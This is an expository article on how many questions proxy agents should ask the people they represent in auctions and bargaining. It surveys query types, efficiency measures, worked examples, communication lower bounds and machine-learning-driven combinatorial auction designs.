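# How many questions a proxy agent should ask: elicitation effort and outcome quality in auctions and delegated bargaining

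## What is a proxy agent, and how is the quality of its decisions measured?

A proxy agent is a program that bids, bargains or chooses on behalf of one person, called the represented person. The agent has only partial information about that person's preferences over the outcome. It can get more through preference elicitation, which means learning what a person wants by asking questions or observing choices. One question and its answer make one exchange. Each exchange takes some of the time and attention that the person hoped to save by using an agent, so the designer has to decide how many questions are worth asking.

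A proxy agent deals with an auctioneer or a bargaining partner on a person's behalf. An auctioneer collects bids, then decides who wins what and at which price. A bargaining partner, human or program, has its own interests and can refuse a deal. Neither has to deal with the represented person directly. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction in which the auctioneer cannot talk to the bidders. Each bidder's proxy agent estimates what the bidder wants, refines that estimate by asking the bidder questions, and uses it to bid.

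### Two examples

The bidding program described on eBay's *Automatic bidding* help page is about as simple as a proxy agent can be. The person enters the highest price they would pay for an item. The program then raises the bid in small steps, just far enough to stay in the lead and never past the limit. If a rival goes higher, eBay tells the person, who may raise the limit. The program asks for only one number, perhaps revised once or twice, which is enough because it only decides how much to bid on one item.

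A purchasing agent has a wider job, since it takes a consumer's instructions and does the shopping. Meta, OpenAI and other companies are introducing such agents, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported, although some retailers, including Amazon, block them. A request for a warm coat under $200 leaves most of the shopper's preferences unstated. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm's *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* uses a shopping agent as a motivating example because the agent needs to know its user's preferences to act correctly for that user.

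The controls that payment companies offer do only part of this work. Under a plan that Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026, users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The payment service in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) lets agents complete purchases with the user's approval. A cap of $200 rules out the $250 coat but gives the agent no way to rank the forty cheaper ones. A request for approval also counts as an exchange with the user, and it is rather wasteful if the agent has asked nothing before it, because the agent learns little from a bare "no" to one coat about which coat the user would approve.

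### What an agent can ask

Many auctions sell several items at once. A bundle is a set of items that a bidder may win together, and a valuation puts a value on every possible bundle. A bidder might value a tablet at $300, a stylus at $20, and the two together at $380. The pair is worth $60 more than the sum of the separate values, because the stylus is nearly useless without the tablet. Six items form 64 bundles, counting the empty one. In a negotiation, a valuation instead puts a value on each complete outcome, such as a job offer with a given salary, amount of leave and starting date.

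A *value query* is a question about exactly how much one bundle is worth to the person. For the tablet with the stylus, the answer is $380.

A *demand query* asks which bundle the person would choose at given prices. With the tablet at $280 and the stylus at $70, our bidder takes both, because the pair is worth $380 to them and costs $350, leaving a gain of $30, compared with $20 for the tablet alone. The agent learns that the stylus adds at least $70 to the value of the tablet and that no other choice at these prices, including buying nothing, would suit the bidder better, but it doesn't learn the exact value of any bundle. In Huang and colleagues' version, the agent proposes a bundle along with the prices, and the person either accepts it or names a better one.

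In a *comparison query*, the agent asks which of two outcomes the person prefers. The answer ranks the outcomes but gives no amounts. A bidder who prefers the tablet to a pair of headphones may value it one dollar more or two hundred dollars more.

A proxy agent can also ask open questions in ordinary language, such as "what do you want it for?" Huang and colleagues describe an imaginary shopper, Carlos, at a market with an apple, a banana and a strawberry. Carlos likes only red fruit and has $7 to spend. That one sentence gives the agent information about all eight possible bundles, since the banana adds nothing to any of them. The agent must still ask or guess whether the apple is red and how much more Carlos would pay for the strawberry than for the apple.

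With a single item, these distinctions mostly disappear. The question "Is it worth more than $50 to you?" is at once a coarse value query, a demand query at a price of $50, and a comparison between the item and $50 in cash.

### Measuring the result

The usual measure of an auction's outcome is efficiency, which is the total value an allocation achieves as a share of the highest total possible. If the item goes to someone who values it at 60 while somebody else values it at 80, efficiency is 75%. The calculation leaves out prices because a payment moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total value.

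Computing efficiency requires everyone's true valuations, which real auctioneers do not know. Huang and colleagues solved this problem by having language models play the bidders. They recorded the value that each of 27 simulated people put on each of the 64 bundles, calculated the maximum value that any allocation could achieve for every group of three, and divided the value that the auction achieved by that maximum.

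Efficiency measures the outcome for the whole group. The represented person's utility is the value of what they get minus the price they pay. We should also subtract the elicitation cost, which is the time, effort, interruption or delay that questions impose, measured in the same units as the outcome where possible. The result is utility net of elicitation cost. If an agent secures a bargain worth $30 to the person but asks questions they would have paid $40 to avoid, the person is worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

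None of these measures assesses how well the agent knows its person. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) contrast preference elicitation with ordinary machine learning, where the aim is to learn an unknown function. An auctioneer who questions bidders faces several unknown functions, one for each bidder, but needs to find only the best way of dividing the goods, an "optimal example" in the paper's terms.

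An agent with less accurate estimates of people's values can still make a better decision, so Huang and colleagues measure accuracy and decision quality separately. Suppose Ann values an item at 90 and Ben values it at 20, on a scale from 0 to 100. An auctioneer who knows only that Ann's value is above 50 and Ben's is below it will estimate them at 75 and 25. The estimate for Ann is off by 15, but the item still goes to the right person. Now suppose the values are 62 and 60, and the auctioneer knows that both lie between 50 and 62.5. Both estimates are within 6 of the truth, but the auctioneer cannot tell who should win. Huang and colleagues measure error as the average gap between a person's values and the agent's estimates of them, using runs with a single bidder, where no item can go to a rival.

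### A worked example

An auctioneer will give one item to either Ann or Ben. Each of them values it at some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely and the two values independent. This is the prior, which is what the agents and the auctioneer believe about the two people's preferences before asking anything. Ann and Ben each have a proxy agent that questions them and passes their answers to the auctioneer, and both answer truthfully. The set-up comes from *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011), which studies how well an auction can do when each bidder may send only a few bits of information.

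An auctioneer who knew both values would always pick the higher one. Two random points cut the range from 0 to 100 into three parts that are equal on average, so the higher value averages 66.67. A coin toss between Ann and Ben averages 50, which is 75% of 66.67.

Next, each agent asks one halving question, "Is it worth more than 50?" The four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. If only Ann or only Ben says yes, that person wins, and the winner's value averages 75. If both say yes, a coin toss picks the winner, whose value also averages 75. If both say no, the winner's value averages 25. The mean over the four pairs (75, 75, 75 and 25) is 62.5, so efficiency is 93.75%.

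A second question halves the interval again, asking about 25 or 75 depending on the first answer. In general, *k* questions to each person sort both values into 2^*k* equal intervals, each of width 100/2^*k*. The auctioneer can go wrong only when both values fall into the same interval. That happens with probability 1/2^*k*, and the coin toss then picks the wrong person half the time. The loss from a wrong pick is the gap between the two values, which averages a third of the interval's width. Multiplying these together gives

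expected loss = (1/2^*k*) × (1/2) × (1/3) × (100/2^*k*) = 100 / (6 × 4^*k*).

Dividing by 66.67 turns this into a share of the best possible value, 1/4^(*k*+1), so that

efficiency = 1 − 4^−(*k*+1).

The formula gives 98.4% for two questions and 99.6% for three. Each further question halves both the chance of a mistake and its average size, so the loss falls to a quarter. After one question to each person, the auctioneer still picks the wrong person a quarter of the time, but only 6.25% of the value is lost because these mistakes occur between people who want the item about equally.

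Blumrosen and colleagues prove that when values are independent and the auctioneer knows their distributions, well-chosen questions make the loss fall in inverse proportion to the square of the number of intervals. An auctioneer who does not know the distributions can still use equal intervals, but can guarantee only that the average loss will not exceed the width of one interval. If everyone's value lies between 50 and 62.5, for example, the first three halving questions will get the same answers from everyone.

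The table gives the average value under two policies after subtracting one point for every answer, on the same scale from 0 to 100. In the first policy, the agents fix the number of questions in advance. In the second, they ask another round only while Ann and Ben are still tied.

| Most questions per person | Efficiency | Net value, number fixed | Answers per person, asking only when tied | Net value, asking only when tied |
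|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50.00 | 0 | 50.00 |
| 1 | 93.75% | 60.50 | 1 | 60.50 |
| 2 | 98.4% | 61.63 | 1.5 | 62.63 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 60.41 | 1.75 | 62.91 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 58.60 | 1.875 | 62.85 |

When the number of questions is fixed, two per person is best. The first round raises the average value by 12.5, the second by 3.13 and the third by 0.78, while each round costs two units, one for Ann's answer and one for Ben's. These gains are the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from an answer before subtracting the cost of asking. The value falls by three quarters with each round, so the third round adds less than it costs. If an answer cost more than 6.25 units, even the first round would not be worth asking.

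The agents can instead ask another question only when Ann and Ben are tied. Once Ann has said yes and Ben no, further answers cannot change the winner, so the agents should stop asking. Half of all cases end after the first round, and half of the remainder after the second. With a maximum of three questions, each person answers 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 on average. Efficiency is 99.6%, the same as with three compulsory questions. Compared with the best fixed plan, people answer fewer questions and the item goes to the right person more often.

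Three is the right maximum because a fourth round would gain less than the two units it costs. When there is a tie in an interval of width *w*, one more round raises the expected value by *w*/8. The width starts at 100 and halves with each round, so the gain is 12.5 for the first round, 6.25 for the second, 3.13 for the third and 1.56 for the fourth. If everybody has to answer the third round, its average gain is only 0.78, less than its cost, because it can matter in only a quarter of cases. It is worthwhile if the agents use it only in those cases.

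Halving is easy to follow, but with two people it takes more questions than necessary. If the auctioneer asks only Ann whether the item is worth more than 50 to her, then gives it to her if she says yes and to Ben if she says no, the average value is half of 75 plus half of 50, or 62.5. That equals the result of asking each of them one halving question. Blumrosen and colleagues also question Ben, but choose his question based on Ann's answer. If Ann says no, her value averages 25, so the auctioneer asks Ben whether his is above 25 and gives him the item if it is. If Ann says yes, the auctioneer asks Ben about 75 instead. The average value is then 65.6 (21/32 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, although the paper prints 0.653), which equals the result of two halving questions to each person but takes two answers instead of four. After the charge, 63.6 units remain, more than in any row of the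 table.

If Ann and Ben must answer one question each at the same time, the best questions for them still differ. Ann is asked whether her value is above roughly 33 and Ben whether his is above roughly 67, and Ben wins if they give the same answer. The winner's value then averages 64.8, or 97.2% efficiency, compared with 93.75% when both are asked about 50. Blumrosen and colleagues also show that honest answers are each bidder's best policy in this auction if the winner pays the lowest value at which he or she would still have won.

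Asking bidders in turn saves only a limited amount of communication, at least for a single item. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that bidders who all answer at once can match any step-by-step auction by sending roughly n times as many bits, where n is the number of bidders. This result concerns the most bits an auction might need, but a person answering questions will care more about the average number. Kress and Boutilier's *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation* (2004) shows how a step-by-step auction with well-chosen price thresholds reduces the expected amount of communication. The auctioneer in a step-by-step auction must tell each side what the other has answered, but with proxy agents these messages pass between programs, and Ann and Ben need never see them.

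## How many questions can a good outcome require?

When Ann and Ben competed for one item, two yes-or-no answers from each of them were enough for 98.4% efficiency. An auction of several items can need far more, because a bidder's values for different bundles may be unrelated. Each item is either in a bundle or out of it, so *n* items make 2^*n* − 1 non-empty bundles. That is 7 bundles for three items, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. A person answering one value query a second, without sleeping, would need 34 years to value every bundle of thirty items.

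Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, in the worst case, no choice of questions can keep the number needed for an efficient allocation from growing exponentially with the number of items. This holds even for a proxy agent that sensibly asks only about the bundles that might matter.

### The communication bound

Their result concerns two or more bidders who may have any valuation in which extra items never make a bundle worth less. If a procedure always finds an allocation with the highest total value, then for some valuations the bidders must communicate at least 2^*n* − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to write out one bidder's whole valuation. It makes no difference what type of question the procedure uses, or whether later questions depend on earlier answers. (Nisan and Segal count numbers in a way that rules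 out packing several of them into the decimal places of one.)

The proof pairs each valuation that Ann might have with a "dual" valuation for Ben, under which every way of dividing the items is equally good. Ben values a bundle *S* at exactly what Ann would lose by giving up *S* from the full set:

dual value of *S* = *v*(all items) − *v*(all items except *S*).

Suppose Ann values A at 3, B at 4 and the pair at 10. Her dual, Ben, then values A at 6, B at 7 and the pair at 10, and all four allocations have a total value of 10. Suppose a second Ann differs only in valuing A at 5. Her dual, a second Ben, values A at 6, B at 5 and the pair at 10, and every allocation again has a total value of 10.

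A procedure that always finds a best allocation must produce different messages for the two couples. Everyone answers from their own valuation alone, so if the messages were the same for both couples, they would also be the same if the couples swapped partners, and so would the allocation. But the only best allocation for the second Ann and the first Ben gives her A and him B, for a total of 12. The same division between the first Ann and the second Ben yields 3 + 5 = 8, while giving everything to either of them would yield 10. No single allocation is therefore best for both new couples. The argument works for any two different valuations of Ann's, so the procedure needs a separate string of messages for each valuation, which takes as much communication as describing it in full.

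Nisan and Segal also prove that the messages in any successful procedure must reveal supporting prices. These are bundle prices at which each person likes the bundle they receive best and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue. The prices may differ from person to person, and a bundle's price need not equal the sum of its items' prices.

Accepting a good outcome instead of the best one reduces communication less than one might hope. An auctioneer can always sell everything as a single lot to the highest bidder, which with two bidders guarantees at least half of the highest possible value. Guaranteeing more than half requires the bidders to send at least as many bits as there are bundles containing exactly half of the items. The proof uses the same pairing, applied to bidders who value any bundle of fewer than half the items at 0, any bundle of more than half at 1, and each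 bundle of exactly half at either 0 or 1. Nobody can then infer the value of one half-sized bundle from the values of the others.

| Items | Non-empty bundles | Bits needed to guarantee more than 50% efficiency with two bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,756 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 138 billion |

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Nisan and Segal calculate that, for forty items, a typist entering 200 characters a minute would need 164 years to enter the bits that finding the best allocation can require. With *k* bidders, selling all the items as a single lot guarantees only 1/*k* of the possible value, and guaranteeing more still takes exponentially many bits when the items far outnumber the bidders.

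The bound holds even if bidders and auctioneers have unlimited computing power, and it does not rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. It applies even to an oracle who already knows the best allocation and only has to prove to an outsider that it is best. Finding the best allocation from known valuations is also hard, but Nisan and Segal point out that programs of their time already did so for hundreds of items. A proxy agent cannot get around the bound by reasoning better, because only the person it represents has the missing information.

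It can get round it by knowing something in advance. The bound covers people who might have any valuation at all, and most people's valuations have some pattern. Nisan and Segal do show that for certain priors even the average amount of communication is exponential, but they built those priors for the proof and do not claim that they are realistic. They also show how much particular patterns help:

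- If the items are substitutes in a strict sense, so that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another, one price per item is enough to support the best allocation.
- If each extra item merely adds less the more a person already has, an exact optimum still takes exponential communication. But an auctioneer who hands out the items one by one, each to whoever would gain most from it, is sure of at least half the maximum and needs only one number per person per item.
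- If the items are identical, an exact optimum takes *n* numbers, while an approximation to within any fixed error takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

### Finding the best allocation without learning the valuations

The proxy agent's task is also easier than the proof might suggest, because the agent doesn't always need the whole valuation. Blum and colleagues give the example of a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 for anything less. If the only rival would pay at most $50 for the complete set, the collector should get everything, and the agent doesn't need to ask what each incomplete set is worth.

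Even a valuation with a very short description can be hard to learn, as an example from Blum and colleagues shows. A person has one special bundle. Bundles with fewer items than the special one are worth 0, and so is the special bundle itself. Every other bundle is worth 1. To learn the exact valuation, an agent has to find the special bundle, and value queries give almost no clue to which one it is. With twenty items, this can take 167,960 queries.

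Finding the best allocation between two such people takes at most nine questions. The agent first finds the size of Ann's special bundle by repeated halving. It then uses two more questions to find two bundles of that size that are worth 1 to her, which is enough because at most one bundle of that size is not. Finally, it asks Ben about the items left over from the first of these bundles. If he wants them, both people are satisfied. If he doesn't, the agent gives Ann the second bundle instead, gives Ben the rest, and stops. This satisfies both people if the first leftovers were Ben's special bundle. Otherwise his special bundle is larger than the leftovers, and no allocation can satisfy both.

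For other valuations the two tasks are about equally hard. Suppose that a bundle either satisfies a person or doesn't, and that an agent has a draft list of the smallest bundles that do. To check whether the draft is complete, Blum and colleagues have the agent invent a second bidder with the dual valuation, whom a bundle satisfies exactly when, according to the draft, the remaining items would not satisfy the real person. The agent then looks for an allocation that satisfies both bidders. If it finds one, the real person's share is a bundle that satisfies them but that the draft doesn't cover. If there is none, the draft is complete. Any quick method for finding allocations between such pairs therefore gives a quick method for learning the list, as long as deleting entries from a list always leaves a valuation the method can handle.

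But an agent may need many questions even when each person has a short list of satisfying bundles. Blum and colleagues arrange the items in a square grid, where any complete row satisfies Ann and any complete column satisfies Ben. Every row crosses every column, so no division satisfies both. They then toss a coin for each item and add one satisfying bundle to each list, the heads for Ann and the tails for Ben. Now exactly one division satisfies both, but a question about any other bundle is very unlikely to reveal it. In a 20-by-20 grid, each list has only 21 bundles, yet an agent using value queries needs more than half a million queries on average. With demand queries that price each item separately, the number needed still grows exponentially with the side of the grid.

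### Valuations that are quick to learn

Additive valuations, where a bundle is worth the sum of its items, are the simplest case, since one value query per item reveals everything. Blum and colleagues credit Nisan with a method for two bidders when one is additive and the other can have any valuation. The agent asks the additive bidder for the value of each item, quotes these values to the other bidder as prices, and asks which bundle they would buy. Giving them that bundle and the additive bidder the rest is the best allocation, and finding it takes *n* value queries for *n* items plus one demand query. A shopping agent that buys separately priced goods is in much the same position, with the shops in place of the additive bidder.

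Zinkevich and colleagues study two richer kinds of valuation. In the first, a tree of simple operations computes the value of a bundle, and each item appears in the tree only once. Each operation adds values up, takes the highest, or adds them up only if every part is present. Someone planning a holiday, for example, might need both a flight and a hotel at the same destination, would use only the best of each, and will visit only one destination. For trees that only add or take the highest, the agent asks for the value of every single item and every pair, which makes 20 + 190 = 210 questions for twenty items. The answers show which operation joins two items in the tree: addition if the pair is worth the sum of its members, or "highest" if it is worth only as much as the better one. Including the third operation complicates the procedure, but the number of questions still grows only with the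 square of the number of items.

The second kind, which they call Toolbox DNF, suits a firm that wants tools, or patents, for particular jobs. Each job has a value and needs a certain set of tools, and a bundle is worth the total value of the jobs it makes possible. With *m* jobs and *n* tools, the number of value queries is at most on the order of *m* times *n*.

For other classes, the questions must include prices. Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío (2020), in *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries*, consider buyers of several units of several substitute goods, as in the auctions through which the Bank of England lends to commercial banks. A list of bids can describe any such buyer's demand. When all the bids are positive, the number of demand queries grows in proportion to the length of the list. Some buyers' demand also requires negative bids, which cancel part of the others,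 and then every method needs a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial. Zhang and Conitzer, in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, study a buyer who values a set of goods at the sum of its *k* most valuable items. They learn the values by posting prices and observing purchases, using a binary search that splits the range unevenly and comes close to the fewest queries possible.

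### An auction that learns a list of bundles

All these methods require the designer to know the right class beforehand. *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) describes an auction that works for any valuation in which extra items never lower the value, and that needs few questions when the valuation is simple.

It represents each valuation as an XOR bid, a list of bundles with a value for each. The person wants at most one entry from the list, so any set of items is worth as much as the most valuable entry it contains. In the auction's demand queries, every bundle has its own price, and the person accepts a proposed bundle or names a better one. The agent can convey a million prices with its current draft and a fixed discount, because each price is the bundle's value in the draft less the discount, and never below zero.

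The auction runs as follows.

1. Each person's proxy agent starts with an empty draft list, on which every bundle is worth nothing.
2. The auctioneer treats the drafts as true, computes the best allocation, and finds prices that support it.
3. Each agent puts its person's bundle and prices to them as a demand query.
4. If everyone accepts, the auction ends. Everyone then has their favourite bundle at prices that also maximise the seller's revenue, and any allocation with this property has the highest total value.
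5. If someone names a better bundle, the draft must be wrong about that bundle or about the proposed one. The agent asks for the value of both to find out which.
6. The agent takes the bundle that the draft got wrong and removes items from it one at a time, asking each time for the value of what is left. If the value falls, it puts the item back. It ends with the smallest bundle that keeps the same value, which must be an entry on the person's true list. The agent adds this entry to the draft, and the auctioneer returns to the second step.

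Suppose a person values {A,B} at 10 and {C} at 4, and no other items are on sale. The table shows the agent's progress until it has the complete list, with prices as high as the agent's draft of that list allows.

| Query | Bundle | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | nothing, with every bundle free | prefers {A,B,C} | the draft is wrong |
| Value | {A,B,C} | 10 | the agent starts removing items |
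| Value | {B,C} | 4 | A goes back |
| Value | {A,C} | 4 | B goes back |
| Value | {A,B} | 10 | C stays out, and {A,B} enters the draft at 10 |
| Demand | {A,B} at 10, with {C} free | prefers {C} | the draft is wrong |
| Value | {C} | 4 | {C} enters the draft at 4 |
| Demand | {A,B} at 10, with {C} at 4 | accepts | the draft is complete |

That makes eight questions, one more than asking for the value of all seven bundles. If the person had named {A,B} at the start instead of the full set, the total would have been seven, which is still no saving. With so few bundles, testing the draft takes at least as many questions as skipping the irrelevant bundles saves.

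But the auction may stop before the list is complete. Suppose the only rival would pay 3 for {A,B} and nothing for C. Once {A,B} is on the draft, a price of 3 is enough to keep the rival out. At that price our person gains 7 from {A,B} and would gain only 4 from {C} for free. They therefore accept {A,B}, and the agent never learns that {C} is worth anything to them. Lahaie and Parkes conjecture that quoting the lowest supporting prices generally reveals less than quoting the highest.

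With twenty items on sale and the same two entries on the person's list, full revelation takes 1,048,575 values. The agent needs at most 47 questions: up to 20 removals for each entry, two value queries to locate each error, and three demand queries. If the person names {A,B} and then {C} without adding useless items, seven questions are enough, just as with three items. In general, a list of *t* bundles drawn from *n* items takes at most *t*(*n* + 3) + 1 questions, so ten bundles drawn from twenty items would take up to 231.

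Goldberg and colleagues observe that this dependence on the length of the list is how Lahaie and Parkes get around Nisan and Segal's bound. The list can be exponentially long, even for a simple valuation. If somebody values each of twenty items at a dollar, and any bundle at the sum, the list includes all of the million or so bundles. Lahaie and Parkes offer an alternative for such people, which writes the valuation as a polynomial with one term per item or interaction. The additive valuation then takes only twenty terms, but a person who wants any one item and no more, whose XOR list has twenty entries, would need over a million, so the designer still has to guess which language will be short.

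Counting questions also understates the effort of answering a demand query. To accept a proposal honestly, the person must be sure that none of a million other bundles is a better buy, yet this counts as one question, just like asking for the value of {C}. Someone who could readily write out their own list would need only one exchange with the agent. Lahaie and Parkes' procedure is for people who can judge particular bundles but would struggle to state their preferences in a formal language. Later versions address this difficulty by letting people answer in ordinary sentences.

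### How much selective questioning saved in simulations

Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, used simulated bidders to test how much an auctioneer would typically have to ask, rather than how much in the worst case. Their program keeps an upper and a lower limit on every bidder's value for every bundle, and tightens these limits by inference after each answer. For example, if a bidder values {A,B} at 10, then {A} is worth at most 10 to that bidder and {A,B,C} at least 10. The program eliminates any allocation that it can prove is no better than another, and stops when it has found an optimal one.

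When the program chose questions at random, it had to ask nearly all of them, even though it skipped any whose answer it could infer. It asked far fewer when it chose at random only among bundles that a bidder could still receive in some allocation not yet ruled out. With two bidders and ten items, it then asked an average of 361 of the 2,046 possible value queries, or about 18%. This share fell as the number of items rose, and did not rise with the number of bidders. Asking about the bundle that appeared in the most remaining allocations worked much worse, requiring between half and all of the values.

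Hudson and Sandholm also tried questions that take less effort to answer. When they alternated value queries with comparison queries, and counted a comparison as a tenth of the effort of a value query, the total effort for ten items fell from 361 to 324. In a *bound-approximation query*, the program asks a bidder to spend a little more effort narrowing the upper or lower limit for one bundle, without requiring an exact figure. The simulated bidders' effort had diminishing returns, so a quarter of the effort needed for an exact lower limit brought it to half the true value. With two bidders and eight items, the total effort averaged 230 units, compared with 1,020 for exact limits on every bundle. Adding comparison queries reduced the average to 172.

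These results are consistent with Nisan and Segal's bound, because a falling share of an exponentially growing total can still grow exponentially. For ten items, the two bidders were asked 361 questions between them, far more than anyone would answer. However, these simulated bidders were unusually hard to question. Hudson and Sandholm had no real data, so they drew each bundle's value at random between the limits set by the other bundles, which left almost no pattern for an agent to exploit. Later auction designs use trained models to choose the questions and detect patterns of the kind these bidders lacked. Hudson and Sandholm's figures are also averages of only ten runs.

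### Rankings and a few values

People often find it easier to rank options than to put a value on them. Suppose each of *n* people will receive exactly one of *n* items, and their agents know everyone's complete ranking but none of the values. Because there are no bundles, a person's full valuation is only *n* numbers. The question is how few of those numbers the agents need to reach a good outcome.

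Researchers measure the loss by the *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total value to the total a method achieves. A distortion of 4 means that the method guarantees 25% of the highest possible total. With rankings alone, the best achievable distortion grows with the square root of *n*, and even this requires random choices and a common scale for everyone's values. If either is missing, it grows at least in proportion to *n*. With a single value query per person, it still grows at least in proportion to *n*.

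*Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) shows that two value queries per person reduce the distortion to the order of √*n*, without random choices or a common scale. The first query asks what the person's favourite item is worth to them. To choose the second, the method makes √*n* imaginary copies of every item and lets people take turns picking their favourite from the copies that remain. It then asks each person for the value of the item they picked, and chooses the real allocation with the highest total value, counting every value it didn't ask for as zero.

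The proof compares this result with the best possible allocation by dividing people into three groups according to what the method asked them. The first group were asked about the item they get in the best allocation, and their values for those items add up to no more than the method's total. The second group picked an item they like at least as much as the one they get in the best allocation. Each item has only √*n* copies, so at most √*n* of these people picked the same one, and the method could have given it to the one who values it most. This group therefore contributes at most √*n* times the method's total. The third group picked something worse, which can happen only if all the copies of the better item were gone. At most √*n* items can run out, so this group has at most √*n* people. Each contributes no more than the value of their favourite item, and together they add at most another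 √*n* times the method's total. The best allocation is therefore worth at most (1 + 2√*n*) times the method's total.

For 100 people, that is a distortion of 21, a guarantee of just under 5% of the best total value. Asking more questions reduces the distortion slowly. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that with any fixed number λ of queries per person, the distortion must grow at least as fast as *n*^(1/λ), so the two-query guarantee cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Earlier work had shown that on the order of log² *n* queries per person keep the distortion below a constant, however many people take part. Similarly, when a group has to choose one of *m* options, two queries per person give a distortion of the order of √*m*, at least when the number of options is not much smaller than the number of people.

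The 5% guarantee for 100 people is much lower than the 93.75% that Ann and Ben reached with one yes-or-no answer each, but it has to hold even if an opponent who knows the method picks the values to make it fail. Ann and Ben's figure was an average over all values between 0 and 100, and their auctioneer knew that these were equally likely and could choose the questions accordingly.

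## How efficient can an auction be when bidders answer few queries?

In simulated sales of radio spectrum, the best current design reaches between 95% and 100% efficiency with 100 queries per bidder, and it requires no prior information about the form of the valuations. Lahaie and Parkes' agent kept a draft of the bidder's valuation, in a language that the designer had to choose well. Newer auctions replace the draft with a statistical model, which a program trains on the bidder's answers and uses to choose the next question. Nisan and Segal's bound still rules out any useful guarantee, so the evidence for these auctions comes from simulations.

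### Choosing value queries with a model

Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, set out the loop on which most later designs build.

1. The auctioneer asks each bidder to value some randomly chosen bundles, usually 50 or 60.
2. A program fits a separate model to each bidder's answers. The model predicts a value for every bundle, including those that nobody has asked about. If a bidder values A at 1 and A with B at 10, the simplest model, which adds up a value for each item, predicts 9 for B.
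3. The program treats the predictions as true and computes the allocation with the highest total value.
4. The auctioneer asks each bidder to value the bundle they would receive in that allocation. If a bidder has already valued it, the program looks for the best allocation that would give them a new one.
5. The program repeats the third and fourth steps with one bidder left out, then with another left out, and so on. The payments depend on these answers.
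6. The program refits the models to all the answers so far, and the loop continues until the query budget runs out.
7. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total value among the bundles that bidders have actually valued, and computes payments from the same answers. The predictions play no part in this step.

The models don't have to be accurate everywhere. Brero and colleagues prove that, if bidders answer truthfully, the value lost is at most the sum of all bidders' model errors on two allocations, the one the models rank highest and the one that is actually best. This is because models that rank a worse allocation above the best one must overrate the worse one, underrate the best one, or both, by a total of at least the true difference in value.

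A more accurate model can produce a worse allocation if its predictions are too slow to search, because the program has to search them hundreds of times per auction. In one comparison, a very flexible model had an average error of 11.5, compared with 15.1 for a model limited to single items and pairs. But the program could not finish searching the flexible model's predictions within a minute, and the resulting allocation was 84.7% efficient, compared with 92.6% for the simpler model.

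The usual benchmark is the combinatorial clock auction, which ten countries used to sell about $20 billion of spectrum between 2012 and 2014. Each round is a demand query, in which the auctioneer quotes a price for each item and every bidder names the bundle they want. The auctioneer then raises the price of any item that too many bidders want, typically by 5%. Once demand no longer exceeds supply, bidders may submit a limited number of extra bids on bundles they choose.

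Brero and colleagues compared their auction with a clock auction in three simulations. In the largest, Multi-Region, 10 bidders compete for 98 licences. Brero and colleagues' auction reached 96.4% efficiency with 500 value queries per bidder, compared with 94.2% for a clock auction in which bidders also reported their values for more than 500 well-chosen bundles. With 18 licences, the clock auction did as well or slightly better. Both auctions reached 100% in the Global Synergy simulation, which has 7 bidders. In Local Synergy, which has 6, the clock auction did slightly better, at 99.9% against 99.6%, because most bidders there want so few bundles that 500 extra bids cover nearly all of them.

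Later designs kept the loop and changed the model. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) reports their efficiency in Multi-Region with 100 value queries per bidder. Ordinary neural networks reach 91.0%, and networks built so that an extra item never lowers a bundle's predicted value reach 91.8%. A Bayesian version, which reaches 92.2%, adds a margin for uncertainty to each prediction and asks about the allocation with the highest total after these margins are added. Some of its questions therefore go to bundles whose values are still uncertain. Asking 100 random questions yields 51.2%, so nearly all of the gain comes from using a model to choose the questions, since the three models differ by little more than a point.

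### What prices reveal

All these versions start by asking bidders to value random bundles, which is hard to do. Soumalias and colleagues compare it to asking a supermarket customer who wants to bake a cake what 30 frying pans and 500 coconuts are worth. Random bundles are also unlikely to include the ones a bidder wants. If a bidder wants all twenty items or nothing, a random value query has about one chance in a million of asking about the full set. A demand query at low prices finds it immediately, because the bidder answers with the bundle it wants.

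By answering a demand query, a bidder also compares the chosen bundle with all the others. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train a model on such answers. The program uses the model to predict which bundle the bidder would choose at the quoted prices. If the bidder chose a different one, the error is how much more the bidder would gain from the predicted bundle than from the chosen one, according to the model. The program then adjusts the model to reduce this error.

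The program then uses the models to set the next prices. It predicts demand at trial prices, raises them where predicted demand exceeds supply, lowers them where it falls short, and repeats this until the two roughly match. The auctioneer quotes only the final prices from this process to the bidders, so they don't have to respond to the many rounds of trial prices.

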